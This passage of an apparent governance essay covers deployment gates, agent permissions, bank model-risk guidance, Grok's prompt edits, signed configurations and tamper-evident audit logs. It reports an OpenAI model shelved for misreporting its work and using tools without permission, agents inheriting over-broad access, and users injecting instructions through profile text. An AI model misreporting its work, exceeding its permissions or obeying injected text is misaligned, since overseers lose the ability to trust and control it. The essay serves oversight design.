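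Employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, which had happened earlier and involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

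In both accounts, an engineer had a great deal of access. Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards, which implies that it had not been mandatory before. The two sides disagree about whether the AI's involvement mattered. In Amazon's favour, a permission check treats a command the same way whoever sends it, so a narrower role would have stopped both the engineer and the agent. On the other side, a role can be too broad for years without causing harm because the people who hold it would never think of deleting a live environment to solve a small problem, whereas an agent may well consider it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Settling this would require error rates per change for both agents and people working by hand.

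"User error" is also an odd name for what Amazon describes. The engineer was the user, but whoever configured the role is usually at fault for a misconfiguration, and whoever designed the process is at fault for not requiring a second approval. Blaming the engineer for both puts them in the moral crumple zone.

Before the incident, only the engineer running the agent seems to have been able to refuse the change. Now a peer can refuse as well. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. The quality of the review is also uncertain. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. In it, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the shared code.

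Amazon's retail business tightened its rules in March 2026. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for a meeting about outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week and that an AI agent took inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki.

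This is also disputed. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI was removed from the document before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was an engineering team's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. Requiring a senior engineer's signature at least specifies who the second person must be, which requiring "peer review" does not.

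### When an agent inherits a person's permissions

An agent that works with a person's permissions can remove a separation between people, even though nobody's role has changed. Suppose that at the benefits agency Maya has permission to build new versions of the fraud model and Tom has permission to deploy them. Both use the same coding agent, and to save time, an administrator gives its account both sets of permissions. Maya asks the agent to fix a fault in the model and get it working for applicants by Monday. The agent fixes the fault and deploys the new version, which the software allows because the agent's account has permission to deploy.

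In the notation of the k-of-n rule, Maya's own permissions are still P(Maya). What she can bring about has grown to

P(Maya) ∪ P(Tom)

An auditor who checks the list of roles would find Maya and Tom properly separated.

The separation can also disappear when the agent serves only one person. Suppose the software lets Tom deploy alone, but he always asks a colleague to look first, as is customary on his team. An agent running under Tom's account gets his permission to deploy, but the custom isn't part of its instructions unless somebody adds it, and even then nothing forces the agent to comply. Similarly, in the Financial Times account of the Kiro incident, a second approval was normal practice but the engineers could go ahead without it.

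A third route resembles one engineer running two agents. Maya can get around any rule against approving her own changes by asking an agent to write a change under its own account and then approving it herself.

Tallam calls the underlying problem "transitive delegation". When agent A hands a task to agent B, B might act with A's authority, with its own, or with neither. Tallam argues that older models of access control don't determine which, because they assume human users, fixed resources and clear boundaries. Transitive delegation would remain a problem even if nobody could trick an agent with malicious text, the danger most work on agent security addresses.

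One cautious answer is to let an agent do only what both it and the person it is working for may do:

P(agent working for Maya) = P(agent) ∩ P(Maya)

The agent could then build for Maya but not deploy for her. If it passed the task to another agent, that agent's permissions would be intersected with the existing ones, so authority could shrink along the chain but never grow. Tallam surveys several recent designs that take a similar approach. In one, by Prakash, each request carries a token that records the whole chain of delegation and can narrow the authority at each step.

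The intersection preserves the separation between Maya and Tom, but it doesn't enforce Tom's custom, because Tom has permission to deploy alone. To enforce it, the gate must require approval from someone other than the person whose authority the agent is using. An organisation that relies on its engineers' good habits should therefore turn the important ones into permissions before it gives agents the same access.

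Stricter checks take more time, though a human needn't review every action. Tallam cites a delegation protocol by Chen in which agents completed 79.5% of actions on their own, while the system passed 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the blocked actions were legitimate.

### Validating bank models before use

Bank supervisors in the United States described most of the steps of a deployment gate long before coding agents existed. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It covered the models banks use to grant credit, value assets and measure risk, and advised banks to validate a model before first use, with more depth for riskier models.

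In general, the guidance called for validators who had not developed the model, would not use it, and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent party reviewed it critically. If validation found serious deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or tightly restrict it, until they were fixed, and to reject the model if they were too severe to fix. Material changes also needed validation, and each model needed a review at least once a year. The bank was to let only approved parties alter the computer code and to log every change.

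The central idea in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. The supervisors doubted that a model's users would provide it, because users are less likely to question a result that favours them. Berg's loan officers, for example, were paid by volume and had little reason to complain about a generous credit score.

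Validators could reject a model under SR 11-7, but the force of a rejection depended on the people who backed them. The guidance called for validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and for their superiors to have enough standing to get problems fixed. It also suggested judging validators' influence by looking for cases where their work had led the bank to change a model or how it used one. An approver who has never refused a model may have seen only good ones, but may also have no real power to refuse.

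SR 11-7 is no longer in force. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which is looser in several ways:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use before validation | Where validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data | Where circumstances such as an urgent business need require it |
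| Independence | Validators generally separate from development and use | Still part of effective challenge, but rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model and its use |

In both versions, a bank that uses a model early should tell the relevant people and add other controls, such as limits on use. But urgency is harder for an outsider to check than a lack of data, because it is a judgement, and the people who want the model are usually the ones who find it urgent. The new guidance lets each bank decide who makes that judgement. A bank that wants its validators to keep their influence could require a named executive outside the business line to sign for any early use.

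SR 26-2 also states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it violates the law or engages in an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They cite fifteen years of supervisory experience and feedback from the industry to justify the new approach. A small bank with a few simple models does have less need for a separate validation team.

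The most important change for AI is in the scope. SR 26-2 applies to conventional statistical models and to AI, except generative and agentic AI, which it excludes because they are new and changing quickly. It says that a bank's general risk management should guide how the bank controls the excluded kinds. The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional fraud score but not a coding agent with permission to change that score's software. The OCC's bulletin announcing the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these kinds.

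### The reported GPT-4 test in India

AI companies have set up their own release reviews. Microsoft describes a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, whose models Microsoft builds into its products. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and Microsoft says GPT-4 was among the models they reviewed.

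The New Yorker later reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's clearance. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

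The companies have disputed parts of this story. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. After the New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, but not that it had bypassed the safety board. Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models, so a test there was not unusual in itself. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

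If the New Yorker's account is right, the safety board had the formal authority to refuse a release but no technical means of blocking it. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and a search engine to put it in, so it could go ahead without overruling the board. To make a refusal technically binding, OpenAI would have had to withhold something Microsoft needed, such as the key to decrypt the new model's weights, until the board approved the release. OpenAI's directors, the forum in this case, could have demanded an explanation, at least from their own chief executive, but one of them learned of the test only by chance.

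### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A more recent decision was against release. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026) writes in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

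Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. A model that does this is poorly suited to inherit an engineer's permissions, because it is likely to use more of them than the engineer intended.

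By refusing, OpenAI gave up a model that Zeff reports was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. But OpenAI still had new products to sell. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further GPT-6 models the week before.

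OpenAI had cleared the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for release on stricter terms. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating did not block the release, but it required stronger safeguards.

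Somebody at OpenAI clearly could refuse to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is less clear who. The researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision. Outsiders can't tell whether Jain's team had the power to stop the release or gave advice that the executives accepted. By the standard in SR 11-7, the shelving is one real instance of a test changing what a company did. If Altman had opposed the refusal and it had still held, that would be much stronger evidence that the testers could not be overruled.

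OpenAI has since brought in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The arrangements include conflict-of-interest disclosures and a process for resolving disputes. Outside assessors improve the independent test in a deployment gate, but they can block a release only if the company gives them that right.

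A refusal to release a model to customers also leaves open whether the company's own staff may use it. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as at release, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring. On the day the shelving became public, the company proposed a check that a model could fail before it was finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

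## The right to tune

An operator can tune a deployed system in five main ways. The table lists them roughly from widest effect to narrowest, and the narrowest tend to be the hardest to notice.

| What the operator changes | What this can affect | Who is likely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, the numbers a model learned in training | Any behaviour, including on subjects the operator didn't mean to touch | Engineers, because the file's hash changes, though they have to test the model to learn what is different |
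| System prompt | Tone, opinions and priorities in every conversation | Anyone who can read the prompt, and users if the replies turn strange |
| Filters, which block certain requests or outputs | What the system refuses | Users, if a filter starts blocking them; often nobody, if a filter disappears |
| Thresholds | The outcome of borderline cases | Few outsiders, because applicants rarely learn their scores |
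| Retrieved documents, which the system looks up before it answers | Answers on the subjects those documents cover | Often nobody, because the system's own files stay the same |

The order is only approximate, and changing one number can have large effects. Suppose the benefits agency's model scores 10,000 applications a month. Of these, 400 score 0.80 or more and another 500 score between 0.70 and 0.80. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the number of investigations from 400 to 900, a larger change than many new versions of the model would cause.

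Retrieved documents are unusual because people with no right to tune a system can change them. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI explained why the newest model of its chatbot Grok sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler". xAI said the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about an earlier Grok scandal (relayed in Willison, 2025). xAI responded by editing the system prompt.

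A filter can also stop working even if no one changes it. X usually found images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with a database of known images, but a newly edited image matches nothing in the database. In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate that Grok then generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

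### Small edits and release review

To measure how much prompt edits alone could change Grok's answers, New York Times reporters asked it 41 political questions through its programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method.

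With its 16 May 2025 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, in which xAI told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The edits therefore didn't give xAI precise control. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave more neutral answers.

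A release with effects this large would normally go through a deployment gate. But a gate checks new versions, and an edit to a live prompt may not create one. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks, said in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) that a new prompt can change behaviour quickly without a full update.

SR 11-7 closed this gap for bank models by covering material changes too, but someone still has to decide which changes are material, and the person who wants the edit is a poor choice. A permitted range works for a threshold but not for a prompt, because one added sentence can affect every answer. For prompts, the deployer can instead specify which passages the operator may edit and have the software run a fixed set of test questions before and after each edit. If too many answers change, the software sends the edit back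 to the deployment gate.

### Two unauthorised edits to Grok

In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, acknowledged that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee, who had come from OpenAI, had meant to help but hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the instruction when users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was "working as it should" because xAI kept its prompts open.

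Openness helped users catch the edit, but only after it was live. Blaming the company's culture also treats the right to tune as a matter of written policy. If an employee could put a new prompt into service alone, they had that right, whatever their colleagues expected.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. The examples in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* include questions about a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match.

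xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that someone had "circumvented" the company's existing code review for prompts. xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
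- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, to catch incidents that automated systems missed.

The statement didn't name the person responsible, give the wording of the edit or explain how it got past review. Engadget noted that the statement also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. VentureBeat thought a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment were all possible. Some people suspected Musk, who had promoted similar claims about South Africa. Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but these are not evidence, because a chatbot has no reliable information about who edited its prompt.

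"Circumvented" could describe several failures. Engineers may have been able to edit the live prompt directly, in which case the review was only a written policy. An administrator may have switched the review off, or somebody may have approved the edit from a colleague's account. Each needs a different fix, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the added checks addressed the actual problem.

### How xAI's remedies fared

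Less than two months later, on 8 July 2025, Grok failed more seriously when it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back deprecated instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The apology, as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the update "independent of the underlying language model".

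Others blamed different causes. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Hall, an outside expert, as saying that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's extremes through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

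These explanations can both be true. The code update may have triggered the behaviour, and the model's training may have made it possible. xAI could have tested this by replaying the same posts with and without the old instructions, but it reported no such results in its apology.

Publishing the prompts did some good. Outsiders were discussing that week's new prompt by 8 July, and the Times could rerun old prompts because it had dated copies. But the record was incomplete. xAI's account of the incident blamed a prompt containing the words "You tell it like it is", and Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text was missing from the published history. xAI evidently published its prompts by hand, and Willison suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

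Other prompts became public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for its companion characters, including one told to convince users of conspiracy theories. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) didn't list these characters' prompts among those xAI had published. Even so, xAI and Anthropic were the only two of the eight developers the institute compared that published prompts for their chatbots.

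xAI may since have stopped. Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatic tracker, showed no change to xAI's repository for six months, about a year after xAI had created it. The tracker can't show whether xAI kept using the same prompts or stopped publishing new ones.

The added checks are harder to judge. In its account of the July update, xAI doesn't say whether a second person approved it. Either a reviewer missed the problem, or the review of prompts didn't extend to the code that assembles them. Review also doesn't stop a change the company wants. The Decoder reports that xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction after the scandal, then on 15 July restored an earlier prompt containing it, so the instruction was clearly deliberate.

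The July update stayed live for 16 hours, a long time for a company with a round-the-clock monitoring team. The team may have noticed late, or noticed early but lacked permission to switch Grok off.

xAI said in July that it had rebuilt the whole system to prevent further abuse. In August 2026, however, users got Grok to post offensive messages by exploiting the text in their own profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). No employee had to edit anything, so a review of prompt changes could not have caught it.

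### Signed configurations

Standard software tools can turn "employees must not change the prompt without review" from a written policy into a permission. A configuration here means everything that shapes the system's behaviour apart from its weights, including the prompt, thresholds, filters and the code that puts them together. The process has four steps:

1. The organisation keeps the configuration in a repository, which stores every version. The version meant for live use sits on a protected branch, a copy that nobody can edit directly.
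2. An operator submits a change as a proposal. The software refuses an approval from the author's own account, and cancels any approval if the text changes afterwards.
3. Once a colleague approves, a build server that no operator can log in to gives the configuration a version number and signs it.
4. The live system checks the signature and refuses to load anything unsigned.

The signature relies on a pair of keys. The build server uses a private key to compute a signature σ from the hash H(c) of configuration c, which includes its version number n(c). The live system holds the matching public key, pk, which can check signatures but not create them. It loads c only if

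Verify(pk, H(c), σ) = true and n(c) > n(current)

The second condition stops somebody from bringing back a prompt that the organisation has withdrawn, since an old configuration keeps its valid signature. To restore an older text on purpose, an operator submits it as a new version with a higher number. The organisation could let one person do this alone for the last approved text, so that a bad edit can be undone when no colleague is available.

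Requiring a second signature on prompt edits would have held up the February edit until a colleague agreed to it. It would also have stopped the May edit if someone changed the live prompt directly, but not if someone approved the edit from a borrowed account. A signature on the prompt file alone would have missed the bad instructions in July, which came from upstream code, so the requirement has to cover that code too.

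Users' posts, profiles and search results change with every request, so nobody can approve them in advance. The system can mark them as data rather than instructions, but language models still sometimes follow instructions that appear in them.

The scheme also depends on who controls the tools. Anyone who can read the private key, replace the public key on the live system or switch off the branch protection can tune the system alone. Administrators often have these powers by default. An organisation that wants to keep the permissions separate should withhold these powers from everyone who writes prompts, and should apply the branch rules to administrators too.

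### An owner who appoints every role-holder

Two-person approval works only if the second person can refuse. When one owner can appoint and dismiss the person who writes a change, the person who approves it and the auditor, each of them can refuse only as long as the owner allows it. The owner also decides which edits are authorised, so the owner's own edits never count as unauthorised.

There is some evidence that xAI works this way. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Musk said he worked on the system prompt himself. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with Musk, told the Washington Post that he often messaged engineers to make Grok more "based". A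 former employee said Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. If his account is true, other staff had good reason not to object.

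Babuschkin denied that Musk had any part in the February edit, and Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether Musk was behind the changes in July. An owner is entitled to decide what a product is like, but nobody inside the company can hold the owner accountable by demanding an explanation for a decision or imposing consequences for it.

Even in such a company, separation stops employees from passing off their own edits as the company's. It also means that the owner either gives orders through named people, who can refuse, resign or later testify, or makes the edit from a named account. But the forum has to be outside the company.

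Publication gives the public something to judge, but an owner who publishes voluntarily can stop. A duty to report to a regulator is harder to drop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but a report filed at release won't necessarily reveal later edits.

Outside auditors can examine what the company doesn't publish. xAI (2025) listed public transparency and third-party review among the subjects of its risk framework. In the successor framework, xAI (2026) notes that it may change its approach over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks, including xAI's, sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. An auditor is most useful when the owner can't end the contract early or stop the findings from reaching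 a regulator.

Courts don't depend on the owner. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, which had bought xAI. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the complaint alleges that Grok made sexual images of real people, including children in the state, and that the companies ignored years of warnings. Musk had said early in the year that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

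Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers about such images and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. If xAI logged every change to its filters with the real name of the person who made it, the court could see who loosened them and ask who gave the order. Without such a log, the state would have to rely more on messages and witnesses.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

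The EU's AI Act can also make an organisation answerable for a system that it has changed. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system in any of three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
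- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial, whatever its size, if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If the provider of the fraud model assessed it for thresholds from 0.60 to 0.90, the agency can choose 0.70 and remain only a deployer. If the assessment covered only 0.75 to 0.90, a threshold of 0.70 is unforeseen, and the agency becomes the provider if the change affects compliance, for instance with the accuracy requirements. The agency's deployer should therefore keep the operators' range within the range the provider assessed.

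A prompt alone can be enough in the third case. Suppose the agency licenses a general-purpose chatbot and an employee writes a system prompt telling it to assess who is eligible for benefits. The weights stay the same, but the agency now has a provider's duties for a high-risk system. The original developer no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must still provide the information and technical access the agency needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

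The Commission uses a different test for those who modify general-purpose models. Under its 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally becomes the provider of the changed model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The test applies to changes to the model's weights, so a new system prompt would never meet it.

Article 25 would have made no difference to the Grok incidents, because xAI was already Grok's provider and its own employees edited the prompt.

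## The right to audit

xAI published no record of who had edited Grok's prompt, so outsiders could only guess. The right to audit exists to make guessing unnecessary. It is the right to read a system's records and to test the system, without permission to change either.

At the benefits agency, the auditor can look up who lowered the threshold to 0.70 and run old applications through the model to see what difference the change made. She can't change the threshold back, because she would then have to judge her own decision in the next audit.

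The auditor needs direct access to the records, because if an operator exports the log for her, the operator chooses what she sees. A made-up application sent to the live system could open a real investigation, so she can test a copy instead, after checking that its hash matches that of the version in service.

### Auditing, monitoring and validation

People often use "audit" for two other activities. One is monitoring, which means watching a system as it runs to catch trouble while someone can still act. For example, xAI promised a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Monitors need either permission to stop the system or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

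Validation is testing before release, as in the agency's deployment gate. The tester can't know how operators will tune the model after release, or which applicants will submit data unlike anything in the old files.

An auditor examines the system in use and the people around it, including the monitors and validators. She might ask how long the monitoring team took to notice a fault, or whether the approver read the test report before signing. She can't judge the monitoring fairly if she is one of the monitors. A small organisation may have to give one person both jobs, but then somebody else should review the monitoring.

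### What a record has to hold

An audit of a decision made months ago depends on what the software wrote down at the time. Six items are the minimum.

| Item | What it settles at the benefits agency |
| --- | --- |
| Who acted | Which operator's account changed the threshold |
| Under which role | Whether the operator used an ordinary right to tune or an emergency permission |
| On which version | Which model and configuration were live, identified by hash |
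| With what input | The number the operator typed, or the application that the model scored |
| Who approved | Which colleague accepted the change, or that the rules required nobody to |
| When | Whether the change came before or after the applicant's score |

With the version and the input, the auditor can rerun a case. She can confirm that the model gives the application a score of 0.74 and that the old threshold would have let it through. A language model may produce a different output from the same input, so its record should include the output too.

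*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites a similar list from compliance guidance, which adds how sensitive the data was and whether the permission check allowed the action. A log of only successful changes would not show that an operator tried 0.55 and was refused before settling for 0.60. The guidance also calls for the software to write each entry as the event happens, because an entry reconstructed at the end of a job depends on somebody's memory or on whatever data survived.

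It is harder to tell who acted when AI agents do the work. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report that machine accounts in companies outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, and warn that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains that organisations rarely verify. They describe a governance model called ARIA that records each hand-over between agents as a separate entry, which anyone with the right key can verify. If Maya's coding agent had asked a second agent to deploy her new version, this record would trace the deployment from the second agent to the first and then to Maya. A log with only the last agent's account would identify only the second agent.

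Logging the inputs also creates a privacy problem, because a full record of the agency's decisions includes personal information about everyone who applied. The agency can store the applications separately, with tighter access controls, and put only a hash of each one in the log. The auditor can then check that the application the agency shows her is the one the model scored.

### A hash-chained log with three entries

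A hash-chained log protects its entries in the way that ContextNest protects documents, with each fingerprint covering the one before. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the function that computes fingerprints, then

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where h₀ is an agreed starting value. The log of the Tuesday on which the threshold changed might look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

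| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:10. Deployer released version 12 with a permitted range of 0.60 to 0.90 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 18:42. Operator A changed the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70. Reason: routine maintenance | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 18:55. Version 12 scored an application 0.74 and sent it to an investigator | b93a | 41f0 |

Suppose operator A finds a way to write to the log and wants to put the blame on operator B.

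1. A replaces "Operator A" with "Operator B" in entry 2. The new text has the fingerprint e258, but the log still lists b93a, so a check fails at entry 2.
2. A overwrites b93a with e258. Entry 3 still gives b93a as the previous fingerprint, so the check now fails at entry 3.
3. A corrects entry 3 as well, which changes its own fingerprint from 41f0 to 0d6b. The chain is consistent again, and nothing inside the log reveals the edit.
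4. The auditor, who copied 41f0 to her own computer on Tuesday night, compares it with 0d6b and knows that somebody has rewritten the log.

The auditor therefore has to keep only one short string. This string is enough to detect a change to any earlier part of the log, and it contains no information about any applicant.

How often she copies the fingerprint matters, because if A had made the edit on Tuesday evening before she took her copy, she would have copied 0d6b and noticed nothing. Deleting the newest entries is even easier than editing them, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. With hourly copies, A has at most an hour to edit or delete an entry unnoticed. A series of copies also helps locate the change, which must come before the first fingerprint that doesn't match.

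### Missing events and false reasons

An intact chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the auditor's last copy. If an administrator changes the threshold in the database without going through the software that writes the log, the chain stays intact.

The auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the log with other evidence. If the last entry sets the threshold at 0.70 but the live system is using 0.65, the log is missing at least one change. If the administrator has already restored 0.70, the settings will match, but an application that scored 0.67 and still went to an investigator would reveal the change. These comparisons work only when a separate record exists and the person who made the change hasn't altered it.

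The chain also preserves false reasons, possibly including the "routine maintenance" in entry 2. Any form that asks users to type a reason can record a false one, including the forms in software for searching licence-plate records. The auditor can at least compare the stated reason with the effect. Routine maintenance shouldn't raise the number of investigations from 400 a month to 900, so an operator who gave that reason should explain the increase.

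### Entries lost when programs write at the same time

Entries can also disappear by accident. Jing, an independent researcher in Yangzhou, built a control layer for AI agents that appends every action to a log file, one entry per line. Jing then measured how many entries survived when several programs wrote to the file at once.

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.66% |
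| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The log was complete when one action followed another, and problems arose only when programs wrote to it at the same time. Two programs can both find the end of the file at the same place and write there, so that one entry replaces the other, or their text can mix. Jing also found 12 "torn" lines, which were broken partway through.

These losses are worse for an auditor than they look, because she usually needs several entries to reconstruct one action. A complete trail in Jing's system consists of the verdict on the action, its execution, a receipt and a closing entry. If each entry independently had a 31.32% chance of being lost, all four would survive in about 22% of cases (0.6868⁴). Real losses probably come in clusters, which would leave more trails complete, but the clusters would fall in busy periods, when something is more likely to go wrong.

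A hash chain would not reliably reveal the loss. Suppose two programs both read b93a as the latest fingerprint and each prepares an entry to follow it. If one entry overwrites the other, the remaining entry still fits the chain. If both remain, the chain forks and a checker wrongly reports tampering.

The remedy is a file lock, an old and simple tool that makes each program wait its turn. The program confirms that its entry is on the disk before it lets the next one in. With this change, Jing lost no entries with one, two, four or eight writers, in five repetitions of each, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay matters little to an operator who changes a threshold twice a month, but it would slow down agents that take many actions a second, and their owners may be tempted to remove the lock.

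Jing also found that the software that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so a person looking at the results could not have known that any were missing. A separate check has to count those lines. After Jing rewrote the search, finding a recent entry among 50,000 lines took 0.83 milliseconds instead of about 164, but finding the oldest one still took 228 milliseconds. Auditors tend to want older entries, though a quarter of a second is tolerable.

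These results come from one program on one Windows computer. The percentages don't transfer to other systems, because the loss rate depends on how often writes collide. An organisation can easily run the same test on its own log by writing a known number of entries from several programs at once and counting how many are recorded.

### Who appoints the auditor, and who reads the findings

A perfect log is little use if the auditor has a reason to overlook what it shows. Berg's risk managers were useful partly because the bank didn't pay them by loan volume. Auditors are often in a worse position, because the organisation they examine chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them.

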